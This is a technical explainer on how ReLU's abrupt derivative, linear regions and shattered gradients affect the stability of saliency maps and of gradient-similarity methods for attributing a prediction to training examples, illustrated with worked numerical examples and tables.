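# ReLU activations, abrupt gradients and the reliability of gradient-based explanations

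## Activation functions, gradients and the explanations built from them

A neural network computes an output, such as a score for the label "dog", from an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, using numbers adjusted during training. Large networks have billions of these numbers, and nobody can tell from reading them why one photograph scored high. Researchers have therefore built methods that explain a single output of a trained network. Many of these methods compute gradients, the derivatives that measure how fast the output changes as something else changes. Some use the gradient to find the parts of the input to which the output is sensitive, and others use it to find the training examples relevant to the output. A derivative describes a function only near one point, so an explanation based on it applies to similar inputs only if the derivative is similar for them too. This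 depends in part on a small component called the activation function, and the best-known one, ReLU, has a derivative that jumps at zero.

### Layers, weights and activation functions

A network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs x₁, …, xₙ by weights w₁, …, wₙ and adds the results to a constant b, the bias, to get z = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b. It then applies an activation function a, a fixed function of one variable, and passes a(z) to the next layer. Without activation functions, any number of layers would be equivalent to a single linear layer. Training shifts the weights step by step in a direction that lowers the loss, a number that measures the network's error on each training example.

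ReLU (rectified linear unit) is the function max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Its slope is undefined at z = 0, so software assigns a value, usually 0. The table compares ReLU with three smooth activations, whose slopes change continuously. In the table, σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1; Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z; and φ(z) is the standard normal density, a bell curve.

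| Activation | a(z) | First derivative | Second derivative | Second derivative at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(0, z) | 0 for z < 0, 1 for z > 0 | 0 for z ≠ 0 | undefined |
| Softplus with parameter β | (1/β) log(1 + exp(βz)) | σ(βz) | βσ(βz)(1 − σ(βz)) | β/4 |
| GELU | zΦ(z) | Φ(z) + zφ(z) | φ(z)(2 − z²) | about 0.80 |
| SiLU | zσ(z) | σ(z) + zσ(z)(1 − σ(z)) | σ(z)(1 − σ(z))(2 + z(1 − 2σ(z))) | 0.5 |

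Softplus is ReLU with a rounded corner, and a larger β makes the corner sharper. The gap between the two functions is widest at zero, where it equals (log 2)/β, or about 0.69 for β = 1 and 0.007 for β = 100. The slope of softplus rises from 0 to 1 whatever β is, but a larger β concentrates the rise in a narrower interval, so the peak of the second derivative increases from 0.25 at β = 1 to 25 at β = 100. The effect of β also depends on the size of the weights. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives the identity that relates any two values of β; for example, softplus with β = 10 equals one tenth of softplus with β = 1 applied to 10z. A network with one β can therefore compute exactly the same function as a network with another if its weights and biases are rescaled to compensate. In practice, however, networks trained from scratch end up with weights of about the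 same size whatever β is, so the choice of β does change the trained network.

*Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) defines GELU as the average output, zΦ(z), of a random gate that keeps its input z with probability Φ(z) and otherwise replaces it with zero. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it to improve accuracy. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a network with GELU had a median error of 20.74%, against 21.77% with ReLU. SiLU, also known as Swish, uses the logistic function in place of Φ. Both GELU and SiLU dip slightly below zero for negative inputs, so their slopes go outside the range from 0 to 1. GELU's slope runs from about −0.13 to 1.13. *Complexity Measures for Neural Networks with General Activation Functions Using Path-based Norms* (2020) shows that GELU's second derivative changes sign at z = ±√2, which is where the slope reaches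 those extremes.

### What current models use

The transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, originally used ReLU. Early language models such as BERT and GPT-2 switched to GELU, and according to *Ghost in the Kernel* (2026), a gated unit called SwiGLU is now widely used. A SwiGLU layer computes two linear combinations of its input, passes one (the gate) through SiLU, and multiplies the two entry by entry before a final linear step: (xW_up ⊙ SiLU(xW_gate))W_down. *Prox* (2026) lists Qwen3, Llama-3 and Mistral among the models that use it, and Raschka's *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison* (updated April 2026) also finds that SwiGLU has replaced GELU. According to *Geometric Monomial (GEM)* (2026), Google's Gemma models use GELU instead of SiLU in the gate.

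Large image models have also moved away from ReLU. The Vision Transformer uses GELU. *DINOv3* (2025), which describes a family of general-purpose image models from Meta, lists SwiGLU for both its 6.7-billion-parameter network and the previous generation's 1.1-billion-parameter network. Researchers still test explanations on older convolutional networks that use ReLU. For example, Myana, Jha and Wu (2026) compare methods on ResNet101, among other networks, in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*.

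Squared ReLU, max(0, z)², which *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 family, does not have ReLU's jump in slope. Its slope is 0 for negative z and 2z for positive z, which meet at zero, and only the second derivative jumps, from 0 to 2. The reasons for choosing one activation over another have little to do with explanation. *Training nGPT* (2026) found that SwiGLU gave a training loss about 1% lower than squared ReLU at the largest scale, but ran up to 5% slower. The paper recommends SwiGLU because a 1% lower loss could be worth 20–25% in training speed.

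SwiGLU is continuously differentiable, but networks that contain it may not be. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that its developers clamped the linear half of SwiGLU to the range from −10 to 10 and capped the gate at 10 to keep training stable. A clamp has slope 1 inside its range and 0 outside, so it brings back a kink, where the gradient jumps, though only at values the developers regard as outliers. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) mentions clamping too. Both model families also split their layers into many sub-networks, or experts, and send each piece of text only to the few that score highest. When a tiny change in the input reverses the order of two experts at the cut-off, one replaces the other, and both the output and its gradient can jump.

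### The input gradient and the parameter gradient

The word "gradient" can refer to two lists of derivatives. The input gradient contains the derivative of the output with respect to each input feature, with the weights held fixed. The parameter gradient contains the derivative of the output, or of the loss, on one example with respect to each weight and bias, with the input held fixed.

A network with a single unit shows both. Let f(x) = v·a(z) with z = wx + b, so that there is one feature, x, and three parameters, w, b and v. The chain rule gives

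- input gradient: ∂f/∂x = v·a′(z)·w
- parameter gradient: ∂f/∂w = v·a′(z)·x, ∂f/∂b = v·a′(z), ∂f/∂v = a(z)

With ReLU, w = 2, b = −1, v = 3 and x = 1, the unit receives z = 1 and the output is 3. The input gradient is 6, so raising x by 0.01 raises the output by 0.06. The parameter gradient, for (w, b, v), is (3, 3, 1), so raising w by 0.01 raises the output by 0.03. In real networks the two gradients can have very different lengths. The input gradient for a 256 by 256 pixel colour photograph has 196,608 entries, while the parameter gradient of the largest DINOv3 model has 6.7 billion. The slope of the activation function, a′(z), is a factor in both gradients, so an abrupt slope can disturb explanations built from either one.

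Saliency maps use the input gradient to score each input feature, and for images they usually appear as heatmaps. The parameter gradient is used to compare examples in training data attribution, which explains an output by pointing to the training examples that contributed to it. Among the gradient-based methods, Grad-Dot and Grad-Cos use the dot product and cosine, respectively, to measure how closely a training example's parameter gradient aligns with that of the case being explained. Influence functions use gradients to estimate how the prediction would change if the training example had more or less weight in training.

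### Three ways to score input features

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, define attribution narrowly, as splitting one prediction into contributions from its features, and keep it apart from explanation by examples. Write f for the output under study, usually the score for one class, and xᵢ for the i-th feature. Three formulas recur throughout the literature:

- Gradient: ∂f/∂xᵢ. The classic saliency map shows its absolute value.
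- Gradient × input: xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ.
- Integrated gradients: (xᵢ − rᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(r + α(x − r)) dα, where r is a reference input, the baseline.

The simplest case is a linear model, f(x) = θ₀ + θ₁x₁ + … + θₙxₙ. Its gradient is the list of coefficients θᵢ, which is the same for every input. Gradient × input and integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline both give θᵢxᵢ, the amount that feature i adds to the total. In a nonlinear network the gradient varies with the input, and these two methods generally give different scores.

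Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Explainability*, use f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) to show that the gradient can be 0 even when the input contributes to the output. The function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At x = 2, the gradient and gradient × input are both 0, although the output would fall to 0 if x did. Integrated gradients avoids this problem by averaging the gradient along the straight line from a baseline to the input. With a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the difference in output between x = 2 and the baseline. Integrated gradients has this property in general, called completeness, which means that the scores of all features add up to f(x) − f(r), where r is the baseline.

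Completeness does not determine which baseline to use. In the same example, a baseline of 1.5 gives a score of 0 because the function is flat from 1.5 to 2, and this score also satisfies completeness. For images, a black picture is a common baseline; Sarpong and Commey also list the average input and a blurred copy of the image. In practice, a sum over a finite number of points approximates the integral; Myana and colleagues used 200 points in their experiments. Averaging gradients along a line also reduces some of the visual noise that plain saliency maps are known for. SmoothGrad targets that noise directly by averaging the maps of many slightly noisy copies of the input.

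### The Hessian

Second derivatives measure how quickly a gradient changes. A function of many variables has one for every pair of variables, and the Hessian is the matrix that contains them all. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the slope in direction i changes as variable j changes. For a small step δ, the new gradient is approximately the old gradient plus the Hessian times δ, so when the Hessian has large entries, a small step can change the gradient considerably. Hessians, like gradients, can be taken with respect to different variables. Saliency maps depend on the Hessian with respect to the input, whereas influence functions use the Hessian of the training loss with respect to the weights.

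With one variable, the Hessian is the ordinary second derivative. Softplus has a slope of 0.5 at z = 0. For β = 1, its second derivative there is 0.25, so a step of 0.1 should raise the slope by about 0.025, to 0.525, which matches the actual value. For β = 10, the second derivative is 2.5, so the same step should raise the slope by about 0.25, to 0.75, but the actual value is 0.73.

The second derivative of ReLU doesn't show how abruptly its slope changes. It is 0 at both z = −0.05 and z = 0.05, yet the slope goes from 0 to 1 between those points. The Hessian of a ReLU network can therefore be zero next to a place where the gradient changes completely. *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019) describes a search for small changes to an image that alter its explanation. The search needs a nonzero second derivative, so the paper replaces ReLU with softplus during the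 search and then tests the resulting image on the original ReLU network.

### Stability and faithfulness

An explanation method is stable if it gives similar explanations for similar inputs that produce nearly the same output. It is faithful if its explanations reflect what the model computes. Nielsen and colleagues call these properties robustness and fidelity and treat them as separate requirements. They describe the usual way to check fidelity, which is to remove the features with the highest scores and see whether the network's performance drops sharply.

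An explanation can have stability or faithfulness without the other. A method that returned the same heatmap for every photograph would be perfectly stable but explain nothing. ReLU's gradient is unstable where it flips from 0 to 1 between two neighbouring inputs, but it gives the model's slope correctly at each of them. Smoothing the gradient makes the explanation more stable by describing a neighbourhood instead of a point. Whether that is more faithful depends on whether the explanation is meant to describe the neighbourhood or the point.

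Myana and colleagues measured the stability and fidelity of ERIG, their variant of integrated gradients. ERIG divides each small change in output along the path among the features, with weights that depend on the squared gradients and a temperature setting. Across eleven image networks, it was on average about 47 times more stable than the next-best method, but its average lead on three fidelity measures was only 0.44%. Stability cannot be the only goal, because raising the temperature evens out the weights until every pixel receives an equal share of the change in output and the map no longer distinguishes a dog from the grass behind it.

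The fidelity figures need some caution because all three measures depend only on how a method ranks the pixels and would not reflect differences in the size of the scores. There is also no agreed measure of fidelity. Sarpong and Commey point to evaluations on the same benchmarks that reach incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful.

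## Why the gradient of a ReLU network jumps

For a given input, each unit in a ReLU network is on if the number it receives is positive and off otherwise. The activation pattern is the list of units that are on. Across all inputs with the same pattern, the network computes one affine function (a linear function plus a constant), so its gradient is constant. The gradient can change only where the pattern changes, and any change there is abrupt.

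### Masks and linear regions

Take a network with two hidden layers, weight matrices W₁, W₂ and W₃, and biases b₁, b₂ and b₃. For a given input x, let M₁ and M₂ be the masks of the two hidden layers. A mask is a square matrix whose diagonal has a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off, with zeros everywhere else. Multiplying by the mask has the same effect as applying ReLU, so the output is

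f(x) = W₃M₂(W₂M₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃

While the masks stay fixed, the input gradient is simply the coefficient of x:

∇f(x) = W₃M₂W₂M₁W₁

Each additional layer adds one weight matrix and one mask to the product. *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?* (Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders and colleagues, 2022) uses this form for networks of any depth.

The inputs that share an activation pattern make up a linear region. Each unit contributes one linear inequality, which fixes the sign of the number the unit receives, so a region is a convex shape with flat sides. *Empirical Studies on the Properties of Linear Regions in Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang and Wu, 2020) studied a network with three hidden layers of 1,024 units each, trained on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. Each of its regions is the set of inputs that satisfy 4,640 inequalities, of which 3,072 come from the units and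 1,568 from the permitted range of the 784 pixels.

Suppose the input moves until a single unit switches on. If z is the number the unit receives and v is the slope of the network's output with respect to the unit's output, the unit adds nothing to the network's output before the switch and v·z after it. Since z is 0 at the switch, this contribution starts from 0 and the output does not jump. But the contribution's gradient goes from 0 to v∇z in one step, however slowly the input moves, unless v∇z is itself 0, for example because every route from the unit to the output runs through units that are off. *On variation of gradients of deep neural networks* (2018) uses the difference between the gradients of two neighbouring regions as a substitute for the second derivative, which is 0 inside every region.

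The parameter gradient jumps too. Katende (2025), in *Why Smooth Stability Assumptions Fail for ReLU Learning*, proves this for a single unit with the loss ½(ReLU(wx + b) − y)². The gradient for (w, b) is (0, 0) when wx + b is slightly negative and close to (−yx, −y) when it is slightly positive. With x = 1 and y = 2, an arbitrarily small change in b can move the gradient from (0, 0) to almost (−2, −2), so no constant can bound how fast the gradient changes across all parameter settings. Katende adds that this does not make ReLU networks unstable in practice, since the gradient can change smoothly while training stays inside one region.

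### The maximum of two numbers

The function f(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁, x₂) needs only one ReLU unit, because it equals x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Its only kink is along the line x₁ = x₂. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are the readings of two sensors, so the output is the higher reading. The gradient is (1, 0) at (0.501, 0.500), where the unit is on, and (0, 1) at (0.500, 0.501), where it is off. The output is 0.501 at both points, which are only 0.0014 apart, but a saliency map would attribute it entirely to the first sensor at one point and entirely to the second at the other.

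With softplus in place of ReLU, the function becomes x₂ + (1/β) log(1 + exp(β(x₁ − x₂))). Its gradient is (p, 1 − p), where p = σ(β(x₁ − x₂)).

| Activation | Gradient at (0.501, 0.500) | Gradient at (0.500, 0.501) | Output at both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus, β = 1 | (0.50025, 0.49975) | (0.49975, 0.50025) | 1.194 |
| Softplus, β = 100 | (0.525, 0.475) | (0.475, 0.525) | 0.507 |
| Softplus, β = 10,000 | (0.99995, 0.00005) | (0.00005, 0.99995) | 0.501 |
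| ReLU | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.501 |

With β = 1 the two gradients are almost identical, but the output is more than twice what it should be. (A network trained with softplus could adjust its weights to compensate, but here only the activation changes.) With β = 10,000 the output is right and the function is smooth everywhere, but the gradients are nearly as far apart as with ReLU because the transition is so narrow. As p rises from 0.12 to 0.88, x₁ − x₂ grows by 4/β, which is 0.04 for β = 100 and 0.0004 for β = 10,000. In the example, x₁ − x₂ changes by 0.002 between the two inputs. A smooth activation therefore stabilises the gradient only if its transition is wide compared with the difference between the inputs. Katende proves a related result: the bound on how fast the parameter gradient changes has to grow without limit as a smooth activation approaches ReLU.

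The jump is a property of the function, not a numerical error. At (0.501, 0.500), raising the first reading by 0.0005 raises the maximum by 0.0005, while raising the second by the same amount does nothing. At (0.500, 0.501), the reverse is true. Both ReLU gradients are therefore correct, but only over a very short range. At (0.501, 0.500), the derivative with respect to the second reading is 0, yet raising that reading by 0.01 raises the output by 0.009. The softplus gradient for β = 100, (0.525, 0.475), does not correctly describe how the original function responds to tiny changes in the readings. But if each reading could be off by 0.01 or 0.02, it would be a fair summary of how much each sensor matters.

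### Shattered gradients

A deep network has many kinks, and their effects can add up until the gradients at two inputs are unrelated. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied how this depends on depth in untrained networks with random weights. Their simplest network maps one number to another and has 200 ReLU units in each hidden layer. They plotted its input gradient at 256 evenly spaced points between −2 and 2. For a linear network, the plot would be a flat line. With one hidden layer, the plot looked like brown noise, the path of a random walk, in which neighbouring values are close but the values drift over longer distances. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the next.

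In their one-layer network, the gradient at x is the sum of the output weights of all the units that are on. As x increases, the units switch on one after another, and each adds a small random weight, typically about 0.07 in size. The gradient therefore follows a random walk, and because each step is small, nearby inputs have similar gradients. As the number of units grows, the gradient converges to Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk.

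In a deep network, a path runs upwards through one unit in each layer, and its weight is the product of the connection weights along it. A path is active if every unit on it is on. The gradient of the output with respect to a unit L layers below is the sum of the weights of all active paths between them. Balduzzi and colleagues assume N units per layer and independent random weights with mean 0 and variance 2/N, a standard choice for ReLU. The weights of different paths are then uncorrelated, and each path's weight has variance (2/N)^L. The covariance between the gradients at two inputs is therefore the number of paths active for both, multiplied by (2/N)^L.

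The count depends on an assumption about the two inputs. Balduzzi and colleagues call a pair typical if each input switches on half the units in every layer and a quarter of the units are on for both, as would happen if coin flips decided. Then:

- Each input has (N/2)^L active paths, so the variance of the gradient is (N/2)^L · (2/N)^L = 1.
- The two inputs share (N/4)^L active paths, so the covariance is (N/4)^L · (2/N)^L = 1/2^L.

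The correlation is therefore 1/2^L, so each further layer halves it. In a network with two layers of 200 units, each input has 10,000 active paths and the two inputs share 2,500 of them, which gives a correlation of 1/4. This model is simplified because it treats the activation patterns as fixed while the weights vary, although in a real network the weights determine the patterns. It still agrees with the plots.

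Skip connections slow the decay, but it remains exponential. In a residual network, each layer adds its result to its own input, so a path can bypass any layer. Each layer then multiplies the variance by 1 + 1 and the covariance by 1 + ½, so the correlation after L layers is (3/4)^L. Dividing each layer's output by √2 keeps the variance from growing but doesn't change the correlation.

Batch normalization makes a much larger difference. It rescales the numbers each unit receives so that they have mean 0 and variance 1 across a batch of examples. In a residual network the variance grows from layer to layer, so the rescaling shrinks the contribution of layer l to roughly 1/l of what has already accumulated. The variance then grows like L and the covariance like √L, which gives a correlation of about 1/√L. If the network also multiplies each layer's contribution by a constant β (unrelated to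 the softplus parameter), the correlation is about 1/(β√L). This approximation is poor when β√L is small. For β = 0.1 and 100 layers it gives 1, whereas the full formula gives 0.7. The table shows values from the full formulas.

| Layers | Plain | Residual | Residual, batch norm, β = 1 | Residual, batch norm, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.056 | 0.35 | 0.96 |
| 50 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.16 | 0.82 |
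| 100 | 8 × 10⁻³¹ | 3 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.11 | 0.71 |

A small β preserves the correlation because it makes the network closer to linear, with each layer doing little more than copying its input. Balduzzi and colleagues found the same contrast in convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The gradients for 256 photographs kept their visible structure in a 50-layer residual network but lost almost all of it in a plain network of the same depth.

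"The Shattered Gradients Problem" also tested whether shattering makes plain deep networks hard to train. The experiment paired ReLU units so that their nonlinearities cancelled and the network was exactly linear at the start of training. These networks trained about as well as residual ones, while ordinary ReLU networks with 198 layers ended up less accurate than a linear model.

The theorems describe networks with random weights, so they don't show that the explanations of a trained network are white noise. Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease during training. The assumption about typical pairs also fails for many networks. It holds on average with batch normalization. Without batch normalization, the share of units that are on for both inputs grows with depth, and by layer 50 most units are either always on or always off. *Initialization of ReLUs for Dynamical Isometry*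 (2018) makes the same point about networks without batch normalization. The gradients of such networks at different inputs can be far more alike than one would expect from 1/2^L.

The more important limit for explanations is that typical pairs of inputs are not close together. The points in the one-dimensional experiment were about 0.016 apart, and two inputs in the same linear region have identical gradients at any depth. The path argument extends to nearby inputs: if a fraction q of the units that are on for one input are also on for the other, the same count gives a correlation of q^L. Typical pairs have q = 0.5. After 50 layers, the correlation is 0.61 for q = 0.99 and 0.95 for q = 0.999. So in a deep network with random weights, an input change that switches off only 1% of the active units in each layer would alter the gradient considerably.

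### Kinks in trained networks

In trained networks, kinks are usually very close to the data. The distance from an input to the nearest kink is the smallest value of |z|/‖∇z‖ over all units, where z is again the number that a unit receives. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) measured this distance in fully connected networks learning to classify MNIST digits. In a network with N units, the average distance stayed between about 0.4/N and 1.5/N throughout training, which for 64 units is between 0.006 and 0.023. *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* (Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2019) examined a four-layer network with 98% accuracy and found that each of its 10,000 test images lay in a different linear region. Half of the images had a kink within 0.0006, and all of them had one within 0.0091.

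Most kinks seem to change the gradient only slightly, so a gradient that is exact only within 0.0006 of an image may still be useful farther away. Zhang and Wu moved away from each of 1,000 test images in 100 random directions, up to a distance of 0.2, and compared the gradient in every region they passed through with the gradient at the image. The cosine similarity was generally high, both for their MNIST network and for a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, though batch normalization lowered it slightly. But these networks had only three or four hidden layers, so the result is little evidence about networks deep enough for gradients to shatter.

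Lee and colleagues tested a deeper network, an 18-layer residual network trained on photographs, with larger changes of up to 8/256 of the brightness range per pixel. The absolute change in the gradient, summed over all pixels, had a median of 777 for random noise and 1,118 for a deliberate search for the worst case. Random noise therefore caused about 70% as much change as the search did, although these absolute figures do not show what share of the gradient changed. Only 42 of the 1,024 images from the search received a different label, so the gradient was unstable even when the predicted label stayed the same. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) had already plotted sharp fluctuations in the derivatives for a single pixel between two images that look identical to a person.

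The number of kinks is a poor predictor of such instability. Gamba and colleagues followed paths between slightly shifted copies of training images and counted the linear regions along them. Training usually increased the number of regions, but that number was at most weakly related to how far the output deviated from a straight line, with rank correlations from −0.15 to 0.27 depending on the network and the training data. As they widened a residual network, the number of regions kept rising, while the deviation first rose and then fell. The functions on either side of a kink were more alike in the widest networks, even though these networks had more kinks.

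The number of kinks near the data also depends on how long the network is trained. Hanin and Rolnick found that it fell slightly early in training and then recovered. Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, trained for much longer, up to 100,000 steps or more, and saw a second decline begin after roughly 10,000 steps. Kinks moved away from the training images and gathered around the decision boundary, where the predicted label changes. Patel and Montúfar (2024), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, ran similar experiments and developed a theory of the density of kinks. In their formula, a unit counts for more if z is close to 0 and changes quickly with the input, and it counts only if an active path connects it to the output. They prove that a low density limits how much the function can vary over the data.

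If this migration is common, gradient-based explanations should be most stable for clear-cut cases and least stable for borderline ones, where people may need them most. Consistent with this, Zhang and Wu found that regions at the decision boundary were usually narrower than those around test images. But many networks are not trained long enough to reach the late phase, and when Humayun and colleagues used batch normalization, they did not find the gain in robustness that accompanies it.

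None of these studies compared ReLU networks with smooth ones. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* by training networks that differed only in how much a Gaussian blur had rounded the corner of ReLU. They used Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10, and Imagenette (ten classes of larger photographs), with ten random starting points for each setting. On average, input gradients were grainier the closer the activation was to ReLU, although individual runs varied. This is good evidence that the activation itself contributes to noisy saliency maps, but less direct evidence about jumps. Graininess is a difference between neighbouring pixels of one map, and a grainy map could stay the same when the input changes slightly.

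## Gradient similarity between examples as an explanation

Explaining an output by training examples requires measuring how much learning from one example affects the output on another. For a single small training step, this effect is measured by the dot product of the two examples' parameter gradients.

### The effect of one training step

Let f(x) be the output for input x, and let g(x) be its parameter gradient. A training step that raises f(x) moves the parameters by η·g(x), where η is the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the step. The output for any other input x′ then changes by approximately the dot product of its own gradient with this movement:

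change in f(x′) ≈ η · g(x)·g(x′)

The one-unit ReLU network from the first section, with w = 2, b = −1 and v = 3, has the gradient (3, 3, 1) at x = 1 and (6, 3, 3) at x = 2. Their dot product is 30. With η = 0.001, a step on x = 1 changes the parameters to 2.003, −0.997 and 3.001, and the output at x = 2 rises from 9 to 9.030, as the formula predicts. The output at x = 1 rises by only 0.019. The step changes the output more at x = 2 because the gradient there is longer.

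Charpiat, Girard and colleagues (2019) arrived at this measure in *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective* while trying to explain a result with satellite images. They had trained a network to align the images with maps of buildings, and its median error was 3.5 pixels although the training maps were misaligned by 18. Their explanation was that the network averages out labelling errors over similar inputs, so they needed to know which inputs count as similar for the network. If a training step on x changes f(x) by a small amount ε, it changes f(x′) by ε · g(x)·g(x′)/‖g(x)‖². In the example above, a training step on x = 1 changes the output at x = 2 by 30/19, or about 1.6, times as much as the output at x = 1. For a step on x = 2, the output at x = 1 changes 30/54, or about 0.6, times as much as the output at x = 2. The cosine of the two gradients is 0.94 in both directions.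 Charpiat and colleagues also prove that in ordinary networks with a linear last layer, two inputs with the same gradient must have the same output.

Actual training steps lower a loss that depends on the label as well as the output. For the squared loss ½(f(x) − y)², the gradient is (f(x) − y)·g(x), the prediction error times the output gradient. Charpiat and colleagues omit the loss because, when labels are noisy, the errors that remain at the end of training are mostly noise. Most attribution methods include it because they aim to measure the effect on the loss.

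### Grad-Dot, Grad-Cos and the influence function

Let u be the loss gradient of a training example and t that of the test case, the prediction to be explained. The true label of a test case is usually unknown, so the predicted label takes its place. H is the Hessian of the training loss with respect to the weights. Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations*, compare four scores of this kind, among others:

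| Score | Formula | What a high value means |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-Dot | t·u | A small step on the training example lowers the test loss considerably |
| Grad-Cos | t·u / (‖t‖‖u‖) | The two examples pull the weights in nearly the same direction |
| Influence function | t·H⁻¹u | Removing the training example and retraining would raise the test loss |
| Relative influence | cosine of H^(−1/2)t and H^(−1/2)u | As for the influence function, but with lengths cancelled |

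The inverse Hessian appears when we estimate the effect of removing a training example instead of taking one more gradient step on it. At a minimum of the training loss, the gradients of all N examples cancel. Removing an example with gradient u leaves a gradient of −u/N, and the weights shift by Δ until the curvature of the loss balances it. This gives HΔ = u/N, so Δ = H⁻¹u/N, and the test loss, with gradient t, changes by about t·H⁻¹u/N. The shift is divided by the curvature because the loss on the other examples rises quickly in steeply curved directions, so the weights move less there. If the curvature is 100 in one direction and 1 in another, a gradient of (1, 1) becomes (0.01, 1), so nearly all of the shift is in the flatter direction.

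This derivation requires a minimum and an invertible Hessian. Deep networks generally have neither, so practitioners add a constant, called damping, to the diagonal of H. K and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, found that small changes in the damping changed the scores a lot. A later section discusses how accurate influence estimates are in ReLU networks.

Normalization removes the effect of gradient length. For a given test case, ‖t‖ is the same for every training example, so only dividing by ‖u‖ changes the ranking. Long gradients tend to come from examples that the network gets badly wrong, such as mislabelled or unusual ones. These have a large effect on almost every prediction, and Grad-Dot ranks examples by that effect. Grad-Cos favours examples whose effect is specific to the test case but, unlike Grad-Dot, doesn't estimate how much the loss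 would change.

### A trained network as a sum over its training examples

All four scores describe a change to a finished network. The derivation for a single step also extends to the whole of training, which gives gradient similarity a stronger claim to be an explanation. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, lets the learning rate shrink towards zero, so that the weights follow a smooth path. At time s on that path, let Kₛ(x, xᵢ) be the dot product of the output gradients at x and at training example xᵢ, and let Lᵢ′(s) be the derivative of the loss on example i with respect to its output. Every training example pushes the output at x at a rate of −Lᵢ′(s)·Kₛ(x, xᵢ). Adding up these pushes from the start of training to the end gives

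final f(x) = initial f(x) − Σᵢ ∫ Lᵢ′(s) Kₛ(x, xᵢ) ds

An example therefore contributes a lot if the network's prediction for it was wrong while its gradient was aligned with that of x. Domingos calls the integral of Kₛ alone the path kernel, K, and rewrites the sum as Σᵢ aᵢK(x, xᵢ) + b. This is the form of a kernel machine, a model that predicts by comparing a new input with stored training examples. For a linear model, the path kernel is the dot product of the two inputs multiplied by the training time. Kₛ is the neural tangent kernel, which stays fixed during training in the limit of infinite width but changes in real networks.

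The theorem assumes that the output is differentiable in the weights, that the loss is differentiable and that the learning rate is vanishingly small. The resemblance to a kernel machine is also looser than the title suggests because, as Domingos notes, the coefficients aᵢ and b depend on x, whereas in an ordinary kernel machine they are constants. A more practical concern for explanation is that Grad-Dot and Grad-Cos use only the gradients at the end of the path, when the network may already fit most training examples and hardly learn from them any more. TracIn, a related method, comes closer to the integral by summing Grad-Dot over several checkpoints saved during training.

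*An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (Bell, Geyer and colleagues, 2023) removes the assumption of a tiny learning rate. In practice, each training step moves the weights along a straight line whose direction depends only on the training gradients at the start of the step, but the gradient of the test output changes along that line. The formula therefore keeps the training gradients fixed within each step and averages the test gradient over the line. The result is exact for ReLU networks too, because the output changes continuously along the line even where its gradient jumps, so the average slope still gives the total change.

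Their experiments used ReLU networks. For a network with one hidden layer and artificial data in three classes, averaging over 100 points per training step reproduced the outputs to machine precision. For a convolutional network on MNIST, the match depended heavily on the number of points. One point per step, which corresponds to the earlier approximations, was not accurate enough, so they used 200. The method also requires saving the weights after every step, which is practical only for small networks. In the artificial data, the examples that contributed most were not simply those closest to the test case. Some examples near a decision boundary had slightly more weight than others of their class, probably because the network was still getting them wrong, and so still learning from them, late in training.

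*On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) extends the theorem to commonly used training methods, which estimate each step from a random batch of examples. The formula holds for the average over many training runs, with an error proportional to the learning rate. Momentum, which carries part of each step over into later ones, adds a weighting factor that fades exponentially with time. RMSprop and Adam, which scale the step separately for each parameter, give less weight to parameters whose gradients have been large. The proofs need the output to be smooth in the network's weights, and the paper notes that ReLU networks satisfy this only within regions where the activation pattern is fixed. The weights can cross between regions many times during training, and the paper leaves that case open.

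### Which score selects plausible examples

The theory does not determine which score gives a person the best examples. Hanawa and colleagues used three tests to compare fourteen scores on six datasets, two each of images, text and tables. They trained logistic regression and neural networks on each dataset and repeated every test ten times with 500 test cases.

- Model randomization: the ranking of training examples should change completely when a network with random weights replaces the trained one.
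- Identical class: the top-ranked training example should belong to the class that the model predicts for the test case.
- Identical subclass: the original classes are merged at random into two, so that cats and lorries, for instance, might share a label. The top-ranked example for a cat should still be a cat.

The table gives average success rates for the last two tests.

| Score | Randomization | Identical class | Identical subclass |
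|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-Cos | passed | 0.996 | 0.753 |
| Grad-Dot | passed | 0.701 | 0.403 |
| Relative influence | passed | 0.779 | 0.659 |
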